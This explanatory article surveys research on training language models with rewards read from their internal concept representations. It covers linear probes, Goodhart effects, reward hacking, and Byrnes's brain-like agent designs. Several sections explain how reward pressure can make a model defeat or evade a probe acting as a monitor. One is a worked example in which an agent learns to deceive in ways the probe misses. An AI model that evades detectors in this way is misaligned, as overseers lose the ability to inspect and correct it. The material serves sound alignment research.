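# Deriving training rewards from a model's own internal concept representations

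## What it means to reward a model by reading its own concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the score usually comes from outside the network, as when people compare two answers or a program runs some code and checks the result. But a trained network also contains patterns of numbers that vary with concepts such as truth, toxicity or another person's suffering. Some researchers have proposed measuring one of these patterns while the model works and using the measurement as the reward.

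Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a system of this kind at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They worked with Google's language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. In a biography of the actress Grace Kelly, Gemma wrote that the young Kelly staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor", which it had made up. A small classifier, or probe, converted the network's internal numbers at those words into a probability that the claim was invented. In the simplest version of the method, a low probability would earn a high reward. Prasad and colleagues instead had Gemma keep, retract or correct the suspect claim, then used further probes to estimate whether a retraction or correction had fixed the problem. Those estimates fed into the reward, and no person or search engine checked the new text during training.

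### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the network computes a few thousand numbers for each token, called activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes a running total, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own output to it. Each token at each layer therefore corresponds to a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions.

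*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information" that stays the same across contexts. The colour red is a concept in this sense, and so would be a unit that people have no word for. A concept representation is a pattern in the activations that varies with the concept. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers look for directions in the whole activation space instead. If φ is the direction for a concept and h is the vector of activations, the dot product φ·h should measure how strongly the concept is present.

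This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find support for its weak form, that some concepts have such a direction, and collect counterexamples to its strong form, that all concepts do. They also warn that a direction that works may be only one of several representations of the same concept. A reward that changes one of these representations may not change the others.

The usual way to find a direction is to train a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the recipe: run a trained model on examples that carry a label for some property, store the activations, and train a separate classifier to predict the label from them. The model's own weights stay as they were. A linear probe has the form

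p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. To fit the probe, a program starts with arbitrary w and b, computes p for each labelled example, and measures the error as −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), in which y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Then it nudges w and b so that the average error falls, and repeats until there is little left to gain.

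*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Its linear probe for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that it scored a random invented item above a random genuine one about 87% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

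AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks claims, and a probe that ranks them well can still give inaccurate probabilities. Prasad and colleagues therefore also checked that their probes' probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Their probe for invented claims had an AUROC of 0.94, and the two that supplied the reward each had 0.88.

Belinkov stresses that a good AUROC establishes a correlation between the activations and the property, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output. The probe may also have learned the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomised labels, which it can match only by memorising. If it does nearly as well on those, the original score is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

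### How a score changes a model

The model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, is the policy. Given a prompt x, it produces several complete outputs, or rollouts. Each rollout y receives a number r(x, y), its reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. Over many rounds the policy climbs towards a high value of

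average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty, which some systems omit.

The algorithm uses only the number r, whatever produced it. For code or arithmetic, r can come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer exactly. Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer. A readout, which is any number computed from activations and taken to measure a concept, can also serve as r. With a probe, for example, developers run a network over the rollout, apply the probe to its activations, and use the score as the reward. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay defending research on such methods, also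 lists a more direct method, in which the probe's score is part of the loss and gradients pass through the probe into the network.

### Why researchers want such a reward

The plainest reason to reward a model this way is that it costs less. A test suite can grade a program in moments, but Gemma's long answers contain about 64 checkable claims each, and checking each claim takes a knowledgeable person or a model with a search engine. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, as a grader with web search would have cost about $344,064 over the first 300 training steps. Computing the probe rewards for the same steps cost roughly $3,818. Gemini still did the fact-checking, but in advance, on the examples used to fit the probes.

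The usual signals can also reward the wrong thing. Human approval favours answers that are fluent, confident and agreeable (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026). *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary for general readers, suggests that earlier training may have taught models to make things up confidently, because fact-checking was too slow to include in the training loop. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a capable model may learn to produce outputs that look aligned without acquiring the intended behaviour. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives examples of goals that barely show in the output, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it had detected that someone was watching.

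Goodfire has larger ambitions for the method. *Intentional design*, an essay on its research programme, compares current training to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket and proposes guiding training with interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally.

A more disputed reason is that a network may represent information that does not appear in its output. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found information about the truthfulness of a model's answers in its activations, though the probes that extracted it generalized only across tasks that need the same skill. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open-weight models and measured how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe on the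 activations beat every score computed from the models' output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples. A reward on rollouts can do little directly in those cases, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy sometimes produces.

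Some of this knowledge may be readable without a probe. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. But the gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO already distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.89, and a single correction to the threshold raised the model's accuracy to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

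The knowledge also need not be private to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On ordinary test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, they gave an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for factual questions, but none for mathematics. This weakens the idea that a model's activations hold special information about its own errors, but a probe that takes little compute is still useful whichever network it reads.

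*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, and that a falsehood resting on a strong learned association produces activations much like those for a fact. A factuality reward based on these activations would then be weakest on the errors the model had learned most thoroughly.

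### Origin, labels and reader

The phrase "the model's own concepts" covers several separate choices, including where the concept comes from. A language model forms most of its concept representations while it learns to predict text, before anyone fits a probe. The network that holds the concept used for the reward need not be the policy. Prasad and colleagues took their rewards from the starting copy of Gemma and note that they could have used a different model.

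Most probes need labels from outside the model to locate a concept. In the Grace Kelly example, labels from Gemini determined which pattern in Gemma's representation counted as "invented". Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label their data with the help of web search, then audited the labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled items. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A probe that copied such labels perfectly would miss about one planted error in five. Random labeling mistakes tend to average out during fitting, but systematic ones do not, and a reward based on the probe would pass them on to the policy.

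A few methods need no labelled examples. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one that answers yes-no questions from activations alone.

It also matters whether the reader, the network whose activations supply the readout, changes during training. A frozen reader keeps its weights fixed, like the starting copy of Gemma. A changing reader is the policy itself or a copy that is updated along with it. If a probe takes its input from the policy, the reader changes even when the probe's weights are fixed, because the policy's activations shift with every update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers keep refitting, but both kinds take their input from the policy.

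| System | Where the concept sits | Who supplied the labels | Does the reader change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, on invented claims | The starting copy of the policy | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | No |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, on harmful answers | The policy | An existing dataset of harmful and benign answers | Yes, with or without refitting of the probe |
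| A typical reward model | A separate language model | People who compared pairs of answers | Usually not |

### The signals in use, and what training may do to them

Probes for invented facts are only one kind of internal reward. In a comment on *goodfire and training on interpretability*, Steven Byrnes claims that human compassion works this way, with beliefs about a friend's welfare acting as a reward even when the friend is far away. Reward models also count, since they usually score a language model's activations with a single added layer. The *reward-lens* library (2026), built for studying reward models, treats that layer's weight vector as the natural axis for analysis. Curiosity methods reward an agent for reaching situations it predicted incorrectly. Other methods reward a language model for being confident, or for giving consistent answers across several attempts. Readouts can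 also serve as filters, for instance to discard rollouts with padded reasoning. Correctness probes estimate whether an answer is right before a verifier checks it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) uses probes to train a model to produce less toxic text.

All of these raise the question of whether rewarding a readout preserves its link to the concept. Researchers fit a probe and measure its AUROC on a fixed set of examples, often outputs of the original model. Training then favours whatever raises the score. Some of the new outputs will contain more of the concept, but others may score well for reasons that were rare or absent in the labelled data. If the model reading the outputs also changes during training, its activations can shift too. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using an AUROC measured before training.

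Early results are mixed. Goodfire reports that its reward probes worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original model's. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a linear probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they included the probe in the reward.

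## How training pressure can separate a readout from its concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, objected to this kind of training in a 2022 list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be lethal. He argued that if developers train a model to trigger a detector of unaligned thoughts less often, some of the training pressure makes the model's thoughts more aligned, but some favours unaligned thoughts that the detector misses, which makes the model harder to interpret.

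In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule. Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with a technique T. Mowshowitz argued that developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehavior. He called breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes quotes both passages in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about language models. But Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent could avoid the most direct form of the problem if its rewards did not directly update its beliefs.

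Yudkowsky's point is about whether the training works. Even if a reward improves a model's behaviour, it could still ruin the probe as a way to inspect the model, which is Mowshowitz's concern.

Both are versions of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

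The paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimization moves outside the range where the correlation held. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure directly without changing the goal. In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. The extremal and causal kinds matter most here because they roughly match the two routes by which a readout's score can reach a model's weights.

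### Two routes from the score to the weights

Write θ for the policy's weights, π(y) for the probability of rollout y on some prompt, and r(y) for the readout's score. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, r depends on θ as well. The average reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all rollouts, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇(average reward) = E[r·∇log π] + E[∇r]

E is an average over rollouts from the policy, and ∇log π appears because ∇π = π·∇log π. The first term changes how often the policy produces each rollout, while the second changes a rollout's score even though its text stays the same.

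Training through the probe uses the second term. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score is w·h + b, so its gradient is

∇r = w·∂h/∂θ

where ∂h/∂θ records how each activation responds to each weight. A small step of size η along this gradient raises the score by about η times the squared length of w·∂h/∂θ, with no change in the text. The expression contains the probe's direction w and nothing else about the concept. A false statement can therefore stay false while its activations move to the side that the probe labels "true".

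If later layers use the direction w to produce the behaviour, a training step that moves the activations along w will also change the behaviour, as the developers want. Wehner and Fritz hope for this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, where they value probes as training signals because probes can reward a good internal process as well as a good output. But later layers may not use w. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that naive versions of this training make the probe lose its effectiveness and leave the behaviour in place.

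Score-only training drops the second term and treats r as a plain number. Most algorithms also subtract the average score, which leaves the advantage A. This subtraction does not change the expected gradient, since the probabilities always sum to 1 and E[∇log π] is therefore zero. The update becomes

E[A·∇log π]

For each rollout, ∇log π is the direction in weight space that makes that rollout more likely, and A sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The probe's direction w affects the update only through A. No term in the update directly targets the activations for a given text.

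This removes the most direct way to defeat a probe, but A is still high for any rollout on which the probe errs in the policy's favour. Byrnes gives the example of an agent whose reward includes a probe for deception. The agent has two deceptive plans available, and only one triggers the probe. No gradient creates the other plan, but if the agent happens to try it, training will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly evades the probe may also earn partial credit, which lets training reinforce evasion gradually.

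Activations can also shift as a side effect of training, because they depend on the same weights as the output probabilities. An update Δθ that makes some rollouts more likely also changes the activations by about (∂h/∂θ)·Δθ. This change can alter the probe's score even though it isn't optimized to do so. Researchers have seen such drift in ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward. If the probe reads activations from the model being trained, the drift also affects later scores.

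People disagree about whether score-only training damages probes less overall than training with gradients through the probe. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that it does more damage, because gradients through one probe would mostly defeat that probe, while reinforcement learning would teach the model habits of thought that also trigger other probes less. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind interpretability researcher who wrote the essay, was less worried about score-only training, but replied that nobody knows how easily it breaks a probe and that someone should run the experiments.

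### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of score-only pressure that is small enough to compute by hand. It concerns rewards learned from human preferences, but the algebra uses only the number r, so a probe's score would behave the same way. A policy can answer a prompt in three ways:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Measured reward |
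|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The measured reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. The spurious feature is 0.2 for the good answer, 0.3 for the mediocre one and 1.0 for the exploit. In a probe, it could be anything other than the concept itself, such as a confident tone, that moves activations along w.

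This reward is good on the starting policy's outputs. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it correctly ranks two different, randomly drawn outputs 92% of the time. A set of 100 labelled outputs would contain about two exploits.

Now train the policy to maximise average reward minus β times the KL penalty. At the best policy, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every output, where π₀ is the starting policy. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one output to another would still bring a gain. Rearranging gives

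π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and more pressure. At β = 0.1, the exponentials are about 493, 122 and 602. Multiplied by the starting probabilities they become 241, 60 and 12, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. The same steps at other values of β give:

| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average measured reward | Average true quality |
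|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The measured reward rises in every row, while true quality rises and then collapses. Mild pressure mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, because their rewards differ by 0.14. The exploit's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good answer's, and the exploit starts out about 25 times rarer, so it takes much more pressure to make it common. Below a β of about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before training, even though its measured reward is higher.

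*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. However little information developers supply about the true reward, some imperfect reward based on that information will improve on present performance if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes catastrophe, unless the reward's specification is astronomically long. Experiments with reward models have found a similar pattern, in which reward rises while quality falls.

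*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem in large models to outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. Strong optimization moves the policy towards these outputs, and superficial correlates of quality then dominate the score, a failure called extremal Goodhart. A high AUROC before training is limited evidence that the scorer will remain reliable, because rare outputs hardly affect AUROC. In Gans's example, less than 8% of comparisons are misordered, but they determine where training ends.

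### Why rare errors can outweigh common ones

Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the problem more generally. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. To represent optimization, they keep only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raise m. They distinguish four results:

- With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum.
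- In the benign case, the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- In the weak case, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

Gans's example ends in the strong case, since the surviving output has the lowest quality of the three.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that G and ξ both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and that the goal varies more than the error. For a high threshold, the average goal among the surviving cases is then about

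m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If the goal has variance 4, the error has variance 1 and the two are independent, this comes to 0.8m. Raising the threshold by 10 points therefore improves the goal by about 8 points. The correlation between M and G among the survivors still shrinks towards zero, so a falling correlation alone does not mean training has started to do harm.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. An extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error, and the average goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

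For a probe, this means that the size of its rare mistakes, and whether they fall on bad outputs, matter more than its average accuracy. Squeezing the score between 0 and 1 limits the size of a mistake but does not remove the problem, because every reward in Gans's example already lies in that range. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures so that their errors partly cancel, and call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. A developer cannot use their theorems to determine which case a particular probe falls under.

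### Three things a better score can mean

The probe's score can be higher after training because the behaviour improved, because the policy shifted to outputs that the probe scores wrongly, or because the representation changed, so that the same unwanted behaviour now produces different activations.

A commenter on Nanda's essay divides the last possibility further. The concept may have moved to a place where a refit probe can find it, or the network may now represent it in a form that this type of probe cannot read, as when a linear probe faces a nonlinear representation. These cases differ in what a frozen copy of the starting model and a refit probe would show:

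| What changed | Unwanted behaviour | Score from a frozen copy | Refit probe on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour improved | Less | Better, correctly | Works |
| Outputs exploit the probe's errors | As much or more | Better, wrongly | Can work, if its examples include the new outputs |
| The representation moved | As much | No better | Works |
| The probe can no longer read the concept | As much | No better | Fails |

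The frozen copy gives the same text the same score however far the policy's activations have drifted. When that score is used as the reward, as Goodfire did for factual accuracy, drift alone can't raise the reward. But this doesn't protect against texts that the frozen copy also scores wrongly.

Real training can mix these cases. In Gans's example at β = 0.01, the policy has stopped giving mediocre answers, which is a real improvement, but it produces the exploit 23% of the time. Average quality is still above the starting level, so a developer who measured only the average would approve the run.

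### When the wanted behaviour is easier to reach

Nanda accepts that adding any term to the loss creates pressure to get around it. But gradient descent generally finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The readout has to be very robust if the policy can do well on the task only by defeating it. If the policy can also do well by behaving as intended, the readout only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn.

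As partial evidence, Nanda cites concept ablation fine-tuning, in which researchers remove unwanted concept directions from the activations during training. This method changes the activations and does not reward a readout, so it supports the general principle more than it supports probe rewards. Goodfire has a similar principle, "not fighting backprop". If the data require a network to learn a concept, deleting one gradient direction for it will eventually fail, because the network will find another way to express the concept.

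Gans's example supports Nanda's view under moderate pressure. The good answer is already common, so the policy shifts toward it first, and the exploit does not overtake it until β falls to about 0.006. But this result depends on the starting probabilities. If they are swapped and the rewards kept the same, so that the exploit starts at 0.49 and the good answer at 0.02, quality drops immediately, from 0.51 to 0.45 at β = 0.1.

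This suggests that the task matters as much as the probe. A model that invents facts can usually raise its score by leaving them out, which is the wanted behaviour, but for a model that cannot solve a problem, the easiest way to raise its score may be to give a wrong answer that the probe scores as correct.

As the pressure grows, the starting probabilities eventually stop mattering, and the model settles on the output with the highest reward. If the good answer scored 0.65 instead of 0.62, no amount of pressure would make the exploit more likely than the good answer. Nanda's argument therefore holds when developers stop early enough or when the intended behaviour earns the highest reward.

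Another view is that robustness depends on how much of the concept the readout captures. Training can easily change a surface correlate of deception without stopping the deception, but it can less easily change a representation the network needs for other tasks, because performance would suffer. Byrnes allows an exception to the objection for interpretability so thorough that it would detect any problematic thought, but calls this a long shot.

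In Gans's example, the share of the reward that comes from true quality, α, is 0.6. The good answer's lead over the exploit is 1.3α − 0.8, which is positive when α is above about 0.615. At 0.62 the good answer wins under any amount of pressure, so a slightly better readout would reverse the final result.

However, a language model can produce far more than three outputs, and some may combine a high spurious score with middling quality. With α at 0.7, an output with the maximum spurious score of 1.0 would beat the good answer if its quality exceeded 0.56. With α at 0.9, its quality would have to exceed 0.81. Exploits are still possible when the readout captures more of the concept, but they need higher quality to win.

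This arithmetic treats α as fixed, which is reasonable for a frozen reader as long as the new outputs resemble those used to fit the probe. When gradients pass through the probe into the policy, α can fall during training, because the gradient w·∂h/∂θ can raise a text's score without improving the text.

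## Rewards tied to concepts in a brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mainly from neuroscience, has made the fullest case for rewarding an agent through a concept that carries human values. He starts with compassion. Learning that a friend abroad is ill is unpleasant, even though we can't see or hear the friend. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* treats this displeasure as a real negative reward that the belief alone can trigger. If Byrnes is right, the human brain already trains itself on a readout of its own learned concepts.

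*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a reward tied to an agent's concepts could discourage harm that nobody would ever detect, which an ordinary reward could not. Most reinforcement learning uses what Byrnes calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. In a contrasting thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporizes a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody could ever find out. Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens would hurt as immediately as a stubbed toe. An agent with a behaviorist reward would incur no penalty for pressing the button.

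### Beliefs, desires and the reward

The proposal is for "brain-like AGI", which nobody has yet built. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. A brain-like AGI would do this with learning algorithms similar to the brain's, and would have a world model, a value function and a reward function.

The world model holds the agent's beliefs. It predicts the next sensory input, and prediction errors adjust its weights. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of someone who opens a wallet hoping to find it full of cash. The person sees that it is empty and believes it, even though the news is unwelcome.

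The value function encodes the agent's desires. It assigns a value to every thought, including thoughts about possible plans, and the agent pursues thoughts with high values and drops the others. Byrnes models this value as a weighted sum over the concepts active in the thought. For example, the idea of a moon poster gets some of its value from the concept "moon" and some from the concept "poster".

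The reward function is a fixed program, which in humans comes from the genome. It penalizes pain and rewards eating when hungry. In Byrnes's design, it also takes a readout of the world model as input. The readout could come from a linear probe or, in principle, from a team of researchers who pause the agent after every step, study its activations for a week and score them for scheming from 0 to 10.

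The learning rules show how the parts stay separate. Let θ be the world model's weights, h its activations and v the weights of the value function, so that a thought has the value v·h. In the simplest version, with learning rate η,

change in θ = −η·∇(prediction error)

change in v = η·(r − v·h)·h

The reward r, which includes the readout, appears only in the second rule. When the agent comes to believe that a friend is ill, r drops, and the value function learns to score whatever led to that belief as bad. As Byrnes points out, nothing in the first rule pushes the belief towards a form that the readout would miss.

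This separation goes further than in score-only training of a language model, where the reward still changes the weights that produce the activations. In the brain-like agent, the reward has no direct effect on those weights. Training on prediction also tends to preserve the concept, because a world model that could no longer distinguish ill friends from healthy ones would predict badly. But the representation of illness can shift as the world model learns, so a probe with fixed weights could stop detecting it reliably.

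### How the reward finds the concept

A brain has this problem from birth because its world model builds unlabeled concepts from scratch. The genome therefore cannot specify which pattern of neurons will come to mean "my friend is suffering". Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and sketches a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

He argues that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain crude innate detectors for things like a scuttling spider, a human face or a human voice. A small learning circuit, which he calls a short-term predictor, takes the world model's activations as input and learns to predict the innate reaction. The predictor is in effect a probe trained on labels from the brainstem. Once trained, it also responds when someone merely mentions a spider behind the sofa, and its output can itself trigger the fear.

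*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why a brain would need this predictor. Otherwise, a person who saw a spider could end the penalty by closing their eyes, and the value function would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. The predictor triggers a real penalty even when the person only thinks of the spider, so the value function keeps treating unseen spiders as dangerous.

The predictor could unlearn what it has learned in the same way. People often think about friends when no face is in view, and if the predictor updated then, it would learn to stop associating such thoughts with people. Byrnes therefore proposes that its learning rate is zero unless a person is physically present, so at other times it still responds but doesn't change. An engineer could copy this by refitting a probe only on cases with trustworthy labels and using it unchanged everywhere else.

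Detecting what a person feels requires more than detecting the person. Byrnes suggests that when someone comes into view, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state. Any feeling the world model represents at that moment can then serve as an estimate of the other person's feeling.

### Giving a concept value directly

Byrnes's earlier *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023) edits the value function and leaves the reward function unchanged. He asks the reader to imagine being completely convinced by the person they admire most that the moon is the best thing there is. The reader would look at the moon more, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards, and oppose anyone who planned to blow it up. All of this would follow from putting a high value on one concept, because other thoughts that include the moon inherit some of that value.

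Developers could do the same to an agent that had learned the concept of human flourishing from human language. They would find the activations that represent it, give them a very high value, and perhaps set every other value to zero. One way to find them is to play videos to the agent and record which activations appear when someone says "human flourishing". But this method might pick out the concept of a person saying those words instead, so Byrnes would first have researchers study when the candidate pattern is active and what it connects to.

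He chose flourishing over a concept such as "I am being helpful and correctable" partly because labels for flourishing are easier to get. An example of the second concept would have to come from the agent itself while it was being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would not show whether it was sincere.

Byrnes does not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and he concedes that it could fail in several ways. An agent that values only flourishing may neglect to recharge its battery. If it starts to value useful habits for their own sake, it may come to prefer them to flourishing. As it learns more, the loosely linked associations that make up its concept of flourishing may also separate, and developers would have no control over which ones it continues to value.

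Developers make the edit only once, so no training run rewards the agent for changing what the readout measures. The concept comes under pressure later, when the agent searches for plans that activate it as strongly as possible. Byrnes argues that the agent would not simply deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to believe that a paper disc taped to the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present values and find it bad.

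A commenter on the plan replied that people pursue stand-ins for their stated values all the time. Many who say they value peace and harmony merely avoid conflict, which makes the conflict harder to resolve. If the value attaches to such a stand-in from the start, the agent will judge any correction by values that favour the stand-in, so Byrnes's argument becomes a reason to expect the mistake to persist.

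The favourable review *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* calls the plan unusually specific and practical but notes that it is untested. Byrnes still listed it as one of his two general approaches at the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*.

### Plans that avoid the trigger

On 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould, Byrnes added a correction to his essay on compassion. He had written that the readout creates no gradient that directly undermines its own faithfulness. He now called this oversimplified, because the reward still reinforces a deceptive plan that happens to evade the probe.

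A small example with the learning rule for v shows how this happens. Suppose the world model has one concept for deceiving the user and another for whatever the probe detects. Plan A activates both, while plan B activates only the first. Deception adds 3 to the reward and the probe subtracts 5 when it fires, so A's reward is −2 and B's is 3. Both value weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent already values an honest plan at its true reward of 0.5.

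| Plan | Reward | Value after A happens once | Value after B also happens once | Value in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deception the probe detects | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| B: deception the probe misses | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Honest plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At first the penalty generalizes as the developers would hope. The agent has never tried B, but B already has a negative value because it shares the deception concept with A. If the agent then carries out B once by accident, B's value rises above that of the honest plan. If A and B both keep occurring, the weights settle at 3 for deceiving and −5 for triggering the probe. The agent has learned to avoid detection, as Byrnes expects to happen with behaviorist rewards.

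Separating beliefs from desires still limits the damage, because the reward cannot directly change the concepts the agent would need to build a plan like B. Byrnes considers this approach much less obviously doomed than using a probe in a language model's reward.

Another possible defence is to pause updates to the value function before the agent's desires fit the reward so closely that they include its errors. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting" in *Reward Function Design*. In the table, B would have stayed at −1 if the value function had stopped learning after the first A. He thinks a single stopping time for all desires is too crude and favours pausing only some updates, as he believes the brain does with compassion. The drawback is that the agent's final desires depend more on the order of its early experiences, and the agent has to extend them to new situations without further correction.

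### Looking away

The value function can also influence beliefs by helping to determine what the agent looks at, reads and thinks about, and therefore what evidence reaches the world model. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. This person can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid reflecting on what they are doing. Ordinary learning from the stories then produces a sincere belief.

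Sympathy gives people a similar motive. Another person's suffering is unpleasant, so the reward favours helping them, but it also favours anything else that stops the unpleasant feeling. The easiest method is to look away and think about something else. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes adds that people may come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or may persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

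Giving a suffering readout more weight in the reward could make an agent help less, because the more painful someone's distress is to witness, the more attractive it becomes to shut them out. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares sympathy to litter in a park. He might pick up one piece, but if a dumpster's worth covered the ground, he would walk to a nicer part.

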